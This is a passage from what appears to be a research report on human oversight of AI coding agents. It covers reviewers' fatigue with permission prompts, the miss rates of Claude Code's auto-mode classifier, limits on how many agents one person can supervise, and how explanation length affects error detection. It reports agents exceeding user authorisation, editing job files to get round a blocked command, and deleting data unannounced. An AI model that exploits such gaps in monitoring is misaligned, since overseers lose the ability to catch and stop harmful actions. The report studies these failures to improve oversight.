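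The evidence that sharing goal information made teams faster is weak. The researchers lowered their significance threshold to 0.017 because they were testing three tasks, and the result for goal information does not meet it. Comparing the fastest teams with the slowest also leaves out the three teams in the middle and makes the difference look larger than it would across all 13.

Working faster could also cause a higher message rate, rather than the reverse. If two teams each send 60 messages, and one finishes in two minutes and the other in three, the faster team sends 30 a minute and the slower team 20, even if the messages didn't help the faster team at all. The researchers also counted "I just dropped off a yellow block" as goal information, so a team that delivered blocks more quickly had more of it to send per minute.

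To find out whether goal information helps, researchers would have to tell some teams to send it and others to send status updates. A 2012 study by Maaike Harbers and colleagues came closer to this with simulated agents. Agents that shared what they intended to do performed better as a team than agents that shared what they knew about the world. But simulated agents don't have human reading limits, so the result doesn't show how many messages a human overseer could use.

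Still, it makes sense to apply this distinction to an agent's reports. "Batch 14 imported" is a status update. "The import skipped 212 records, and the old database has the only copy" is goal information, because it affects whether the engineer should approve the deletion. To send goal information, the agent has to know what she is about to decide. A message's type depends on the task as well as the wording. For example, the location of a yellow block was goal information only while the team still needed a yellow block.

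### Two meanings of implicit coordination

Researchers use "implicit coordination" in two ways, which makes their findings easy to misread. In Entin and Serfaty's 1999 paper, it means anticipating what teammates need, which includes telling them things unasked. But the 2004 chapter on communication overhead that they wrote with Jean MacMillan describes it as acting together without needing overt communication. A report that nobody requested therefore counts as implicit coordination in the first sense but as a failure of it in the second.

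*Teamwork in Acute Care Teams* (Zimmermann, 2022) uses the term in a way closer to the second sense. One study in the thesis followed medical teams as they repeated the same simulated task several times. Its measures included how many words the teams used and what share of tasks they coordinated without speaking. Sperry's best naval teams talked more than the weakest ones, so they would probably look less implicit by these measures. Zimmermann also notes that findings on implicit coordination are not always conclusive. The use of one term for two different things may be part of the reason.

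The best naval teams and the fastest block-collecting teams sent more unrequested messages than the others. For someone designing an AI agent, these results support choosing the agent's reports well more than leaving them out, even though good teams are said to coordinate implicitly. The best evidence here for leaving reports out is Sperry's suggestion about standing orders, but an order works without further messages only in situations the leader foresaw when giving it.

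Whether an agent volunteers information or acts on a guess also affects what an overseer can check. If an agent tells the engineer, unasked, that the backup is complete, she can check that by counting its rows. If the agent guesses that she would want the old database gone and deletes it without telling her, she has no claim to check and no chance to stop the deletion.

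## What repeated requests and many agents do to attention

An agent that stops and asks before each risky step gives its overseer a chance to prevent mistakes, but every request uses some of her attention. If one agent asks for approval a hundred times a day, she may stop looking closely because the requests are nearly always harmless. With ten agents that each ask occasionally, she may look closely at every request and still reach one too late, or fail to notice that an agent has gone wrong without asking.

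### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on how well people review permission prompts.

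A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

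The testers rejected 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
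| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added less than one percentage point. A reviewer who saw only a few prompts a day might add more, but the experiment didn't test that.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This is unusually direct evidence that repeated requests make oversight worse. But the testers were already missing most of the commands at the start. If they had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. They may have picked up a habit of approving prompts in earlier work, or they may never have read the prompts carefully.

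There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic was using them to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have assumed that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting, so developers working on a live database might do better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters chose those points at random. People who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group could contain more careless testers even if nobody's attention had changed.

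The comparison with the classifier also lacks false-alarm rates. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own use, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

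In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it has largely stopped attacks that hide malicious instructions in what an agent reads.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign of approval fatigue, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

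The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If two commands in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.8% of them. The comparison with plans isn't conclusive either, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to how closely they read it, such as preferring another approach or remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. A command is usually one small step in work they have already requested, so they have less to disagree with.

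Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from individual commands to the overall direction of the work, so turning on automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that a user has stopped overseeing the agent.

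Prompts can also fail when people pay attention to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on their files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, agrees to run whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt carefully won't show whether that is safe.

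Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

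### Why the catch rate might fall

Psychologists have described several effects that could produce the decline in Anthropic's experiment. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

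People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, whether or not they are tired. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has more reason to expect another harmless one than a tester who has approved five, so this effect could also grow over a session.

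Habituation is a weakening response to something people encounter repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to security dialogues after seeing them many times. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a related finding that people accept consent dialogues with little thought when they look like familiar boilerplate. Permission prompts are especially prone to habituation because a dangerous request usually differs from a harmless one only in the command.

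Anthropic's data can't separate these effects because testers' time on the task, the number of harmless commands they had seen and the number of similar-looking prompts they had seen all increased together during a session. A further experiment could change one of these at a time. A rest should help if the cause is the vigilance decrement, more frequent dangerous commands should help if it is low prevalence, and a change in the prompt's appearance should help if it is habituation. The classifier's steady performance makes it less likely that the explanation is that commands planted later were harder to recognise as dangerous.

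It would also help to know how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. Suppose they rejected 3% of them early in a session. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones (d′) fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If they rejected only 0.5% by then, that ability hadn't changed and they had just become readier to approve. The low-prevalence effect works mostly in this second way. An employer could try planting occasional test commands if people have only become readier to approve, but breaks or clearer prompts might do more if they can no longer tell the commands apart.

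An informal comparison comes from a browser game in which players approved or denied an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock, making 409,000 decisions in all. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, about 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed a third of these on average, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, a far smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed. This fits the low-prevalence effect, though the players also knew they were looking for threats. Their miss rate dropped over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a game, when they may have been rushing to fit in more decisions.

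The threat players missed most often was a command to run an innocently named script, which 64.7% of them approved. A log directly above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. The explanation players needed was short and already on the screen, but most either didn't read it or didn't connect it with the command.

### Asking about fewer actions

If people stop fewer dangerous actions as requests pile up, an agent that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires a little with each request, rather than a study of real reviewers. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures suggests the same.

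Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through it. If it asks about all 200, and its overseer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, she stops 0.8 of the ten on average. If it asks about only the 20 actions that look riskiest, and eight of those are dangerous, she stops 1.4 on average at the 17% catch rate. Selective asking would do better as long as the 20 requests included at least five of the dangerous actions. She would miss most of the dangerous actions either way, but with selective asking she would have 180 fewer prompts to read and could use that time for checking.

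Companies have quickly begun to automate approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex, in which a second agent approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of a restricted environment. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan.

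How safe this is depends on which actions the filter recognises. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling unneeded computing jobs. The user's aim is clear, but the limits of what the agent may do are easy to misjudge. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel her old job for ticket 4812, but the queue also contains a job with almost the same name that she hasn't authorised it to touch.

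The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%, partly because it didn't review edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that users can inspect and undo them later. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs or data instead. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

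Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also tested one model with the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since given more information about its surroundings. They didn't have people review the same actions, so the benchmark doesn't show that a human would have done better. The results do suggest that the 89% figure applies only to clearly dangerous commands. An overseer who treats it as a general guarantee may stop looking for actions that seem ordinary but affect the wrong thing.

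The billing example from the start of the report shows another limit. In the design that Anthropic first described, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. This kept the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and adding the missing material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. The classifier might well have blocked the billing deletion as irreversible, but it couldn't have found the 212 skipped records because they appeared only in the output. The engineer would still have had to find them herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

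### How many agents one person can supervise

A filter that cuts requests from one agent may simply allow its overseer to start several more. Researchers who study robots have a formula for how many one person can control, which they call fan-out:

Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of its overseer's attention, she can attend to four others while it works. The formula therefore gives 20/5 + 1, or five agents.

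This assumes that she turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time, WT, to the formula:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits five minutes before she attends to it, the answer becomes 20/10 + 1, or three agents. An agent may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her.

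Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones in 30-minute sessions. Delays from unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the person's decision aid. These figures are rough because only three people used each aid.

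The aid with the worst result highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. People who had it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones with problems. In the harder session, drones waited longer for attention than they did with a simpler timeline that showed the same schedule without recommendations.

Under a report-by-exception arrangement, the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This arrangement did better, but predicted capacity still dropped by 36%, mainly because people failed to notice other problems. Operators can have even less time to veto an action outside the laboratory. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe Patriot missile batteries that shot down two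 friendly aircraft in 2003. The batteries' operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch in automatic mode, which was too little time to work out whether the target was real and hostile.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this loss of awareness to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does on its own, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state, so she is least prepared to step in when she most needs to.

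The formula also helps show when an explanation is worth reading. Reading is part of interaction time, so two extra minutes of it let an overseer supervise more agents only if they reduce waiting by more than two minutes. A short message that an agent is stuck could easily do this, but a detailed account of routine progress probably couldn't.

Longer-running agents don't automatically let one person supervise more of them. If an agent can work alone for 40 minutes instead of 20, but its overseer needs 10 minutes to review the work instead of 5, the basic formula still gives five agents. The overseer can supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than the agent's working time.

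Fan-out was designed for independent robots with similar jobs, and it fits AI agents imperfectly. A robot's operator can often see when it has stopped or left its route, but a coding agent may keep building on an early mistake while its reports look normal, so its overseer doesn't know when the neglect time ended. A delay mostly wastes time if the agent has stopped to ask for approval, but an agent that has gone wrong without asking may do more damage the longer the overseer takes to notice.

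### A ceiling on busy time

An overseer who supervises as many agents as the basic formula allows has no spare time, even if no agent ever has to wait for her. For example, five agents that each need five minutes of her attention in every 25 keep her busy all the time.

People seem to perform worse well before that point. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and knew less about what was happening. From this and similar studies, Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. Cummings and colleagues note that air traffic controllers also do worse with about 16 or more aircraft.

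In the example above, three agents keep the overseer busy 60% of the time and four keep her busy 80% of the time, so a 70% ceiling would limit her to three. The formula with five minutes of waiting happens to give the same number. The ceiling also fits the simple queueing model described earlier, in which a ten-minute request waits about 23 minutes on average when she is busy 70% of the time, and the wait rises steeply above that level.

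The 70% ceiling is still only a rough guide. The missile experiment tested just three numbers of missiles, so it showed that performance fell somewhere between 12 and 16 but not exactly where. Cummings and Mitchell also call busy time a gross measure, because it treats all interaction alike. An hour of 40 simple approvals and an hour on one confusing log may be equally busy but not equally tiring. The ceiling also comes from people who controlled vehicles and missiles rather than people who read long technical reports.

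According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because the research mixed monitoring with intervening. The paper's own study had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated vehicles without intervening. Coventry University, where the researchers work, says that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. That number doesn't directly apply to coding agents, because their overseer would also have to read their work and decide what to approve.

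### How developers share out their attention

Developers who use agents every day have found their own ways to keep the load manageable. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, 12 used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

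Much of their oversight happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out plans with it, and split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. They reviewed its work after it finished but rarely watched it while it ran. Most never looked at its reasoning unless something prompted them to, such as an unusually long run.

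This is a sensible way to divide limited attention. One developer said that checking every step would make him too slow, so he settled the requirements and the plan in detail first. The same approach may partly explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans, since correcting a plan takes less time than correcting the code written from it.

Reviewing the finished work was harder. Developers took longer to understand an agent's code than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to read everything again, because it might have changed other parts too. They reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

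Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts in these reviews. They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything that looked wrong. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a library or programming language well, and one developer gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers.

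Each shortcut reduces the amount of reading but can miss a different kind of error. Reading a plan won't show whether the agent followed it, and tests won't catch faults they don't cover. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Two agents may also agree because they share a mistake. In the billing case, a test that every record in the new database had a valid date would have passed because the import had skipped the 212 records with unusual dates.

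The interviews show how these developers described their work, not how many errors they caught, so the shortcuts may have let very few mistakes through. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to glance at the work or skip monitoring. Someone whose agent works for several hours has more reason to use the same shortcuts, and those shortcuts could fail in more places.

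## What happens as one explanation gets longer

An overseer reviewing one output from one agent still has to decide how much of the explanation to read. More detail can help her find an error, but it can also persuade her that a wrong answer is right. Experiments have found signs of both effects, though many measured agreement or overall scores instead of how often people caught errors.

### Early experiments

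Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran some of the first large tests of whether people oversee a model better when they can see how it works. In their experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its inputs and suggested price.

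People were best at predicting the model's suggestions when it was transparent and had two features. But transparency didn't help them make better use of its good suggestions, and it made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The researchers tentatively attributed this to information overload. Someone busy working through the weights may not notice that the apartment itself is strange.

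Isaac Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation slow to use. They gave people sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens' meals and medicines, and asked them to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation, or say whether it would change if the facts did. Newly defined concepts slowed people down most, longer rule sets slowed them less, and repeated terms had the least effect. Accuracy showed no clear pattern like this. Two explanations with the same number of words could therefore leave an overseer with quite different amounts of time for checking.

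Other early studies found that people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with an explanation as without one. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021), 199 people used either simple explanations or designs that pushed them to think, for example by making them wait for the AI's advice. The second approach reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to accept correct advice, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses an explanation format based on what overseers prefer could easily choose a bad one.

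### Finding errors in short and long answers

The most direct test of length is a small study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 professionals judged 15 answers that ChatGPT had written to critical-thinking questions. The researchers sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three equal groups by length. They made seven answers wrong by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning as it was, so a careful reader could find the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow.

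The first two rows of this table give the researchers' estimates. The last two follow from their other figures.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers stopped | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |
| 95% interval | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| Right answers rejected | 28.5% | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

People couldn't tell correct short answers from incorrect ones. They caught about twice as many errors in medium-length answers and also rejected fewer correct answers, so the difference isn't just that they were more willing to call an answer wrong.

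The evidence for this apparent peak is weak. The intervals overlap, and there were only seven wrong answers, two or three for each length. If the medium group had two, and people caught one 90% of the time and the other 20%, the group's average would be 55% even if length had no effect. Friedman and colleagues adjusted for differences in question difficulty, but each question came with an answer of only one length. Seven wrong answers are therefore too few to separate the effect of length from the effect of the question.

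Reading time probably doesn't explain the drop for long answers either, because the longest answer takes 38 seconds to read at the average speed. All the answers were much shorter than the 400-word summary in the billing example, so the experiment didn't test the lengths that agents often produce.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer explanations on many more people. In the preregistered experiment, 559 people each solved ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had help from a chatbot that gave only its answer, its answer with a short summary of its reasoning, or its full reasoning followed by a button that revealed the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored five out of ten, so anyone who copied every answer would score about five.

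| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Average session, in minutes | 43 | 59 | 51 |

Summaries raised trust without improving scores, and people shown the full reasoning solved significantly fewer problems than either other group. Fernandes and colleagues don't report what share of the chatbot's wrong answers people caught, but the scores give a rough lower limit. People shown only the answer averaged 6.18. At most five of those points could come from accepting the chatbot's correct answers, so they must have corrected at least 1.18 of its five wrong ones, or 24%. The same calculation gives 22% for summaries and 9% for full reasoning. The true rates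 were higher if people also rejected some correct answers.

Length may not be the only cause. The full reasoning came from a smaller, openly available model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups saw output from GPT-5. The two models did equally well on the chosen problems, but the smaller one may have written less clearly. Only the full-reasoning group had to press a button to see the answer. Session times aren't quite comparable, because people who saw any reasoning also had to answer questions about it.

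The workload scores hardly differed, so an employer who relied on the NASA-TLX for early warning would have missed the drop in performance. People's comments suggest the scores may have stayed similar because reading reasoning without testing it doesn't feel like hard work. About 35% of those with full reasoning said they used the chatbot as their main source of answers. Only about 10% described the reasoning as a burden, including one who asked the chatbot to summarise it.

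### Explanations that win agreement

A longer explanation can change decisions without helping anyone find errors. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) had people choose routes with advice from an AI system whose explanations ran from 50 to 1,000 Japanese characters. People accepted more advice with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. Acceptance didn't differ significantly between 100, 300 and 1,000, so the researchers put the threshold for winning agreement at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. Choosing a route was a matter of preference in this task, so the study couldn't test whether people were right to accept the advice.

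A hiring experiment found a similar plateau in a task with right answers. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide whether to hire imaginary candidates. In the first 20 rounds, people and the AI system both had information on each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, people also had information on personality fit, which mattered more than either, and the researchers told them the AI system didn't have it. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, one line of reasoning, or three.

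In the second half, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The extra information also helped them less when they saw reasoning. From the first half to the second, their accuracy rose by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

These smaller gains don't prove that people made worse decisions. Reasoning had slightly improved their accuracy in the first half, which left them less to gain in the second. The text also appeared at 20 words a second, about five times the average reading speed. Unless they went back over it, many people shown three lines of reasoning may have read no more than those shown one, which would explain why the extra length made so little difference. Still, people agreed with the AI more often after seeing its reasoning,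 even though they had already made their own decision and knew what it was missing.

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, is the source of reports in 2026 that written explanations stop people from making useful corrections. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health competition, making 3,002 decisions in all. They worked either alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

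Evaluators did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. The rationales made them follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators with rationales were particularly likely to follow advice to reject an entry, including entries that an expert panel thought should go through. The evaluators could have stopped these mistaken rejections by overruling the AI.

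*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the same study by Lane and colleagues, reports no significant difference between bare recommendations and rationales on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

The size of the overall effect is less clear. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026) reports agreement of roughly 75% among people given an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, and 54% among people working alone. That would mean most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. The experiment compared giving a rationale with giving none, so it doesn't show whether a longer rationale would have been more persuasive than a short one.

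### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In these studies, explanations either didn't help or did harm. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether an explanation helps depends on how much effort it saves. People can accept an AI system's answer with almost no effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They will use the explanation if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

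A check is worth making if it takes less than p × k × V minutes, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, k is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and V is the harm of missing it, measured in minutes of the overseer's time. For example, if one answer in five is wrong, a check always finds the error, and missing it does harm equal to 30 minutes of her time, then a check is worth up to six minutes.

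If an overseer can do the task herself in two minutes, she may do so with or without an explanation. If the task takes 20 minutes and the explanation lets her check the answer in three, she will check an answer she would otherwise have accepted blindly. If working through the explanation takes 10 minutes, she will probably still accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

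Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions like "left, up, right". When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so the explanation always contained evidence of the error.

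In easy and medium mazes, people shown the highlighted route accepted wrong answers about as often as people shown only the answer. In the hard mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, they accepted wrong answers less often. Written directions described a route just as completely but didn't help at any level of difficulty, because following them took about as much effort as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the theory predicts.

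The most striking result came from a version that coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Each of them saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate of overreliance could still be several per cent. A more important limitation is that the program has to locate the error before it can colour it. That is easy to program for a maze. In most work that people give to AI agents, a tool that located errors so reliably would remove much of the need for an overseer, although AI-written critiques are an attempt to come close to it.

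Some agent work does allow quick checks of this kind. In the billing example, a three-line table could give the record counts of the old and new databases and the name of the database that the backup came from. If the counts were 1,204,310 and 1,204,098, the engineer would see in seconds that 212 records were missing. The full log contains the same facts, but finding them could take hours.

### How far the cost account goes

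The effort needed to check an explanation helps explain several of the conflicting results. Following a full chain of logic takes about as much effort as solving an LSAT problem, so people had little reason to do it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) gives a similar example, in which people could check an AI system's reading of a passage by reading the passage or by studying an equally demanding explanation. In the apartment study, the quickest way to spot the overpriced apartment was to notice its three bathrooms, and the model's weights didn't help people do that.

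It may also explain the difference between objective and subjective criteria in the screening experiment. An evaluator can check a claim about an objective criterion against the application, but she can't look up whether an idea is original enough, so she has no easy way to test a rationale for calling it unoriginal. Records of mouse clicks fit this explanation. When the AI recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, evaluators who clicked more overrode it more often, especially if they had a rationale. But the clicks don't establish whether checking led to disagreement, since someone who already disagreed may have clicked around for support.

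The account is less able to explain why some explanations do harm, since an explanation can persuade people who haven't checked it. If people ignore anything that takes too much effort to check, a long explanation should be useless but harmless, as the written directions were in the mazes. But people solved fewer logic problems with full reasoning than with none, and they agreed more often with a hiring system that they knew lacked the most important fact.

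The design of the maze experiments may have hidden this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed things that might affect trust. They called the AI system's answers "suggestions", told people they could reject them, and avoided describing the system in human terms. A well-written paragraph also sounds more confident and intelligent than maze directions such as "left, up, right", so a longer paragraph may be both harder to check and more convincing.

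Sander de Jong and colleagues found in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) that partial explanations reduced overreliance. If people overrely on AI because checking takes effort, partial explanations should have increased it, since they leave out some of what a person needs to check the answer. Both could be true if a gap in the explanation also makes people less comfortable accepting the answer. They have to fill in the missing part before the answer makes sense, and may notice problems with it while doing so.

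A shortened explanation can still leave the reader nothing to work out. The brief reasoning in the hiring experiment was partial too, since it kept only the first line of argument from the extensive version. But that line already led to the recommendation, and people agreed with it almost as often as with the full version. The explanation in one of the maze experiments had a more useful gap, because its highlighted route stopped where it met a wall. The 16 people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation, but their results didn't clearly differ from those of people who saw the whole route.

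This suggests that an agent shortening a report should cut the argument for approval before the evidence. An engineer who reads "backup complete, so the old database is safe to delete" can approve the deletion without working anything out. If she sees only when the backup was made and what it copied, she has to decide for herself whether deletion is safe.

### Showing detail in steps

A designer could also keep all the detail but show it gradually. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then wrote a critique of it. They saw a summary or a detailed explanation, either all at once or in steps they could open.

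People who opened the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques of the tool. They reported about the same workload as people who read summaries, despite reading much more. Those who got all the detail at once didn't consistently write better critiques than those who read summaries. People found summaries more comfortable but wrote weaker critiques after reading them, which again suggests that preference is a poor guide to which explanations help.

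This result is promising but needs repeating, because each group had only about eight people and the project's public description includes no effect sizes. Also, a person who can write a good critique of a tool and name weaknesses in the data might still approve a particular wrong recommendation.

Showing an explanation in steps also has a risk that this experiment didn't test. The participants had to write a critique, so they had a reason to keep opening steps. An overseer who has approved dozens of harmless requests that day may never open the second step, particularly after reading in the first that everything went well. Stepwise display would work better if the first step included anything unusual that happened. The engineer would have opened the details of the import if 212 skipped records had appeared in the first line.

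An overseer's results don't seem to depend mainly on how much information an explanation contains. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of help with meal planning for people with diabetes and calculated an information load for each. Accuracy improved significantly with two of them: the AI's confidence level, which tied for the lowest load, and a visual explanation, which had the second highest. Each group had only 18 people, and the paper's abstract gives a different list of the kinds that helped, so these results can't settle which format is best.

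### Operators who did better with more information

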